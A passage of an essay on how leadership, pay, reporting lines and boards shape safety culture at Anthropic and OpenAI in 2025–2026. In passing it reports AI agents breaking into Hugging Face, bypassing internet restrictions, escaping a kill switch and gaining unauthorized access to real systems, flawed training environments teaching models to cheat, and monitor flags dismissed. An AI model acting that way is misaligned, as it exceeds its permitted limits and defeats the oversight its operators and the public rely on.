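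The company still chooses its staff carefully. A few days before it listed its shares in November 2026, Amodei told investors that every hire goes through a culture interview, and that the company has turned down technically gifted people who didn't fit. Gomez, in *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*, also quotes him as saying that he spends "probably 40, 50 percent" of his time on talent and culture. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* describes the long talks he gives staff twice a month about trustworthy AI and its effects on the world. It reports that people close to the company find the atmosphere cult-like, and quotes a lead engineer, Boris Cherny, as saying, "We exist to make AI safe." Kunda's engineers at Tech said similar things with a slight smile. Cherny may well be sincere, but one engineer's remark to a columnist doesn't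 show whether his colleagues are too.

Anthropic's employees also tend to stay. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that 80 per cent of the people Anthropic had hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 67 per cent at OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. A functionalist could take this as evidence that the selection works. But people also stay at a company that is doing well, and in Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*, Michael Shamos, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests that engineers' preferences are cyclical and follow whichever company has the hottest model.

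Hiring people who care about safety also doesn't ensure that they agree on what it requires. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects to Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". An employee who accepts the remark can work all weekend to beat a rival to a release and regard this as safety work, while her colleague may think safety requires delaying the release. Both would do well in an interview that asked whether they cared about safety, and they would discover their disagreement only when a deadline arrived.

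### Pay and promotion

When Meta offered some AI researchers very high salaries in 2025, Amodei refused to match them. According to TechRepublic, he said Meta was trying to buy alignment with a company's mission, which "cannot be bought". His claim closely matches the interpretive view, although an employer who would rather not pay more also has a financial reason to believe it.

Money still affects Anthropic's staff. Gomez reports that the company's valuation at its listing included employees' stock options and restricted shares. Many employees, in safety as well as product roles, therefore gain when the share price rises, and a delayed launch can lower that price. A functionalist might worry more about the shares than about a bonus for launching early, because the company can cancel a bonus scheme much more easily than it can take back shares.

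Staff may learn more from promotions than from pay, since everyone can see who got the job. They can't see why, though, so if the company promotes a tester who once held up a release, her colleagues may think management valued her caution, or that she got the job in spite of it.

### Authority to stop a launch

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that rivals were rushing out their own models and that Amodei was closing an investment round valuing the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and the company released it slightly late.

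The warning turned out to be mistaken, which makes the case more informative. Any company can honour an employee whose warning prevents a disaster, so staff learn more from what happens to someone whose mistaken warning delays the company by a week. If she keeps her standing, her colleagues will feel able to report things they are unsure about; otherwise they will wait until they have proof, which may be too late.

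The case is weaker evidence that staff could stop a launch themselves, because they persuaded the chief executive and he made the decision. A week is also a fairly minor delay, so we can't infer what he would have done if they had asked for three months.

### The reporting line of safety staff

BP gave its safety managers a reporting line that bypassed the heads of their business units, but OpenAI seems to have moved in the opposite direction. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a spokesperson said in 2025 that the company had put safety governance under a Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms, and had spread its work on catastrophic risks across several teams.

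In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team that assessed those risks at the end of July. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* adds that senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

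Even if the report is right, functionalists could disagree about whether the change made OpenAI less safe. A biologist who sits with the people building a model will hear about problems sooner than one in a separate department. But she may also answer to a manager who wants to launch it, which BP's reform was designed to prevent. An interpretive scholar would ask how staff interpreted the timing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked employees to cut back on "side quests", and its agents had just broken into another company. If staff concluded that catastrophic risk was now a side quest, they would have thought so however well the reporting lines were designed.

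The people at the top of the reporting line also keep changing. OpenAI moved its head of preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024, and Obsolete reports that his successor had stepped down by the following spring. Engadget reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, had left by August 2026. A new head takes over the post immediately, but engineers who talked informally with her predecessor may take a year to trust her.

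### What a board is supposed to do about culture

A board can create a safety committee, but it can't make employees trust it. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 addressed a letter of concern to its Safety and Security Committee, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They may have thought the committee would listen, but they also published the letter on X, and they had already lost their jobs. Anthropic's founders went further and agreed to hand control of the board to a group of experts with a limited financial stake in the company, as Vox reported in 2023. This gives directors less reason to favour a launch, but it doesn't help them find out what happens during testing.

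The UK Corporate Governance Code describes what directors might do about that. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a British regulator, publishes the Code for companies in two UK listing categories. The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) requires these companies to apply its principles and either comply with its more detailed provisions or explain why they don't. Anthropic filed its listing documents with the American securities regulator, so the Code is only a model for its directors.

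Principle B of the UK Corporate Governance Code, quoted in Mondaq's *Organisational Culture development over time*, requires the board to satisfy itself that the company's purpose, values, strategy and culture are aligned. It also requires directors to "promote the desired culture". Under Provision 2, the board should "assess and monitor culture and how the desired culture has been embedded". The part about embedding applies from January 2025, according to the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 Key Changes*.

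"Embedded" is a functionalist's word, since people embed something that already exists. The FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) similarly makes the board responsible for establishing the culture and has the chief executive drive the embedding. But the FRC's *Creating positive culture*, a 2021 report drawing on roundtables and interviews, quotes David Nish, a Vodafone director, as saying "Boards don't create cultures". He thinks the people in the organization and the communities where they work create them. The two positions are compatible if the board's duty is only to influence the culture.

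The guidance is most useful for the sources it suggests to boards in addition to surveys: non-disclosure agreements, exit interviews, near misses, staff turnover, and decisions about recruitment, reward and promotion. Most of these records exist before anyone asks about the company's culture, so staff have had less chance to prepare the expected answer. The directors of an AI developer could check how many of the last twenty people promoted to senior technical posts had ever delayed a launch. If none had, the directors could ask the chief executive why.

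Much of what a board knows comes from the chief executive, who also has more influence on the culture than anyone else. The guidance lists a dominant chief executive among the signs of a possible culture problem. John Morgan, another director quoted in the 2021 report, considers a lack of honesty one of the biggest barriers, because people say what they think the listener wants to hear. The FRC doesn't remove this difficulty, because it samples 100 companies and assesses how well they report against the Code. A company could get good marks for describing a culture its own staff would not recognize.

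### Leaders' conduct when safety costs money

Staff learn little about a company's priorities from a safety decision that requires no sacrifice. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a decision that did require one. It had postponed early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays". Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks was a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

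Because no incident prompted it, this delay is better evidence of leaders' priorities than a pause after an accident would be. Its cost is harder to judge. About two weeks earlier, Amodei had told investors that the focus on safety fitted well with selling to businesses, and a company whose customers buy from it because they trust it may gain from a delay. thezvi reports that Amodei, replying to Calvin, listed other choices that had been expensive for Anthropic and pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. His own staff, like the critic, see what he decided but have to guess why.

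### OpenAI after Hugging Face

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic. His complaint about computing power is more useful because someone with access to OpenAI's records could check it. He was describing OpenAI in 2024, though, and much has changed there since.

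In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, after another agent got around a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI paused training more widely, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It then shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits, according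 to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

A functionalist would find this encouraging. Schein counts leaders' reactions to crises among his primary levers, and OpenAI's leaders reacted by giving up training time and a product. But David Robinson, the safety employee who resigned that autumn, argued that OpenAI deals with safety problems only when they emerge. Tom's Hardware reports that one of his examples was a "kill switch" that had failed to stop a rogue agent. Both training pauses fit his description because they followed incidents, though the shelved model fits it less well, since OpenAI found that problem in its own tests before release.

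These acts show what OpenAI's leaders decided, but they don't show what beliefs its staff now share. An engineer who watched the pauses may have concluded that safety came first, or that management was afraid of Congress. We can't tell which from the pauses, because a company could have ordered the same ones out of sincerity or fear.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been the main technical contact with METR. He says OpenAI told him, with nothing in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns.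 It also says it agrees with the recommendations in their letter. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and many of OpenAI's own staff probably can't either. Even if the company is entirely right about all three dismissals, an engineer who doesn't know which message crossed the line may send METR fewer messages. If a sacking is harder to explain away than a reward, these dismissals could influence the remaining staff more than several pauses.

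The three say that their dismissal is having a chilling effect, but they have an obvious interest in the dispute. METR could offer better evidence, since it knows whether OpenAI's staff have become more guarded. OpenAI's board could learn even more. It could read the personnel files and check whether others had shared similar material without losing their jobs, which would help it judge whether the decision was fair. To find out what staff learned from the decision, it would have to ask the remaining safety staff, without their managers present, what they now think they are allowed to say.

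### Anthropic without its pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to how dangerous its models are. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

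Two months later, in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which it published at the end of August. Models learn by trial and error in these environments, and a badly built environment can teach a model to cheat. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems and reinstated them only after a fix. The company also began a security effort in early April. It temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

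All of this happened before Anthropic discovered in July that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. It then paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Someone who judged Anthropic by its documents would have rated it lower in February and missed what it did in April. The April measures don't prove that culture had taken over the pledge's role, because they also made business sense. The company needs training tasks that work and doesn't want anyone to steal its models. The freeze covered changes to the environments, not all training. Like OpenAI's pauses, these were decisions by leaders, and they don't show what the 150 engineers thought of being moved.

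According to the August post, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, as a functionalist would advise. An interpretive scholar would first ask what a flag had come to mean to the reviewers. That spring, new environments were arriving faster than the company could check them. A reviewer with a long queue may stop seeing each flag as a possible danger and start seeing it as something that is holding up a colleague. Shortening the queue would help that reviewer more than tightening the criteria.

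Other problems lasted longer. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, the earliest intrusion by Anthropic's models, in April, went undetected for about three months. The company began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safeguard that did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months.

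These failures happened at a company where many employees sincerely care about safety. People can care about a danger without knowing which log to read, and those who think of themselves as careful may check less. The failures don't prove that anyone checked less for this reason, because overloaded staff could have missed the same things. But a board that interviewed every employee and found them all committed to safety would still not have known that the filters were off.

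### Employees as a source of culture

Staff can also influence their leaders. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries. In an August post, Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for greater coordination on pacing, presumably this one. In September, Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". The order of events suggests that employees pushed their leaders towards this position, but leaders who already held it may have made employees feel safe signing.

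Almost a quarter of the signatories (267) were anonymous. Some may have feared their employers, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online. If one company's staff signed anonymously far more often than another's, its board should want to know why. The total is less informative, because the list leaves out people who disagreed with the statement or never heard of it.

In November, Axios reported on internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen people. According to NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, some researchers at the two companies questioned whether to keep developing new models. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* adds that employees felt executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks. OpenAI replied that it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases,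 and Anthropic said it could delay or withhold a release even at a commercial cost. Two dozen people are a small part of either workforce, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But if many of their colleagues agree with them, leaders need to listen to these researchers' concern about safety and avoid driving it out, rather than install it.

Some safety researchers at the two companies may share more with one another than with the product staff at their own company. They also change employers, and TechRepublic reports that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. When someone like Leike moves, one company gains a person who will object and the other loses one, although neither board planned it.

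The FRC's guidance lists "sub-cultures" among the signs of a possible culture problem. This is sensible advice if a sales office follows its own rules on bribery, but bad advice for a company that needs some of its people to be more worried than the rest. If a board made everyone think alike, testers could lose their habit of raising doubts early. However, a worried minority isn't enough on its own. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that many of its safety goals will need large company-wide efforts, with many departments working together.

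### Growth and competition

Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Opinion, and in 2025 it was hiring 2.68 engineers for every one it lost. Its founders could once explain themselves to each newcomer. If a company doubles its staff in a year, at least half its employees have been there for less than a year, and they learn much of the culture from one another. Amodei's talks give them all the same words, but how they act on those words depends more on the team they join, and perhaps on whether its manager is behind schedule. According to the FRC's 2021 report, a culture initiative is likely to fail without middle managers, who become a barrier if their targets conflict with it.

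Leaders also can't control their rivals. Anthropic can decide to delay a release by six weeks, but a product team that watches competitors release new models in the meantime may conclude that the company can't be this cautious and still compete. In his November essay, Amodei called for laws that would require risk assessments and independent testing, and let regulators block releases they consider too dangerous. Such laws would impose some of the same delays on every company, so caution would put each one at less of a disadvantage. But staff would also learn less from a delay, because they could no longer tell whether their leaders cared about the danger or were only obeying the law.
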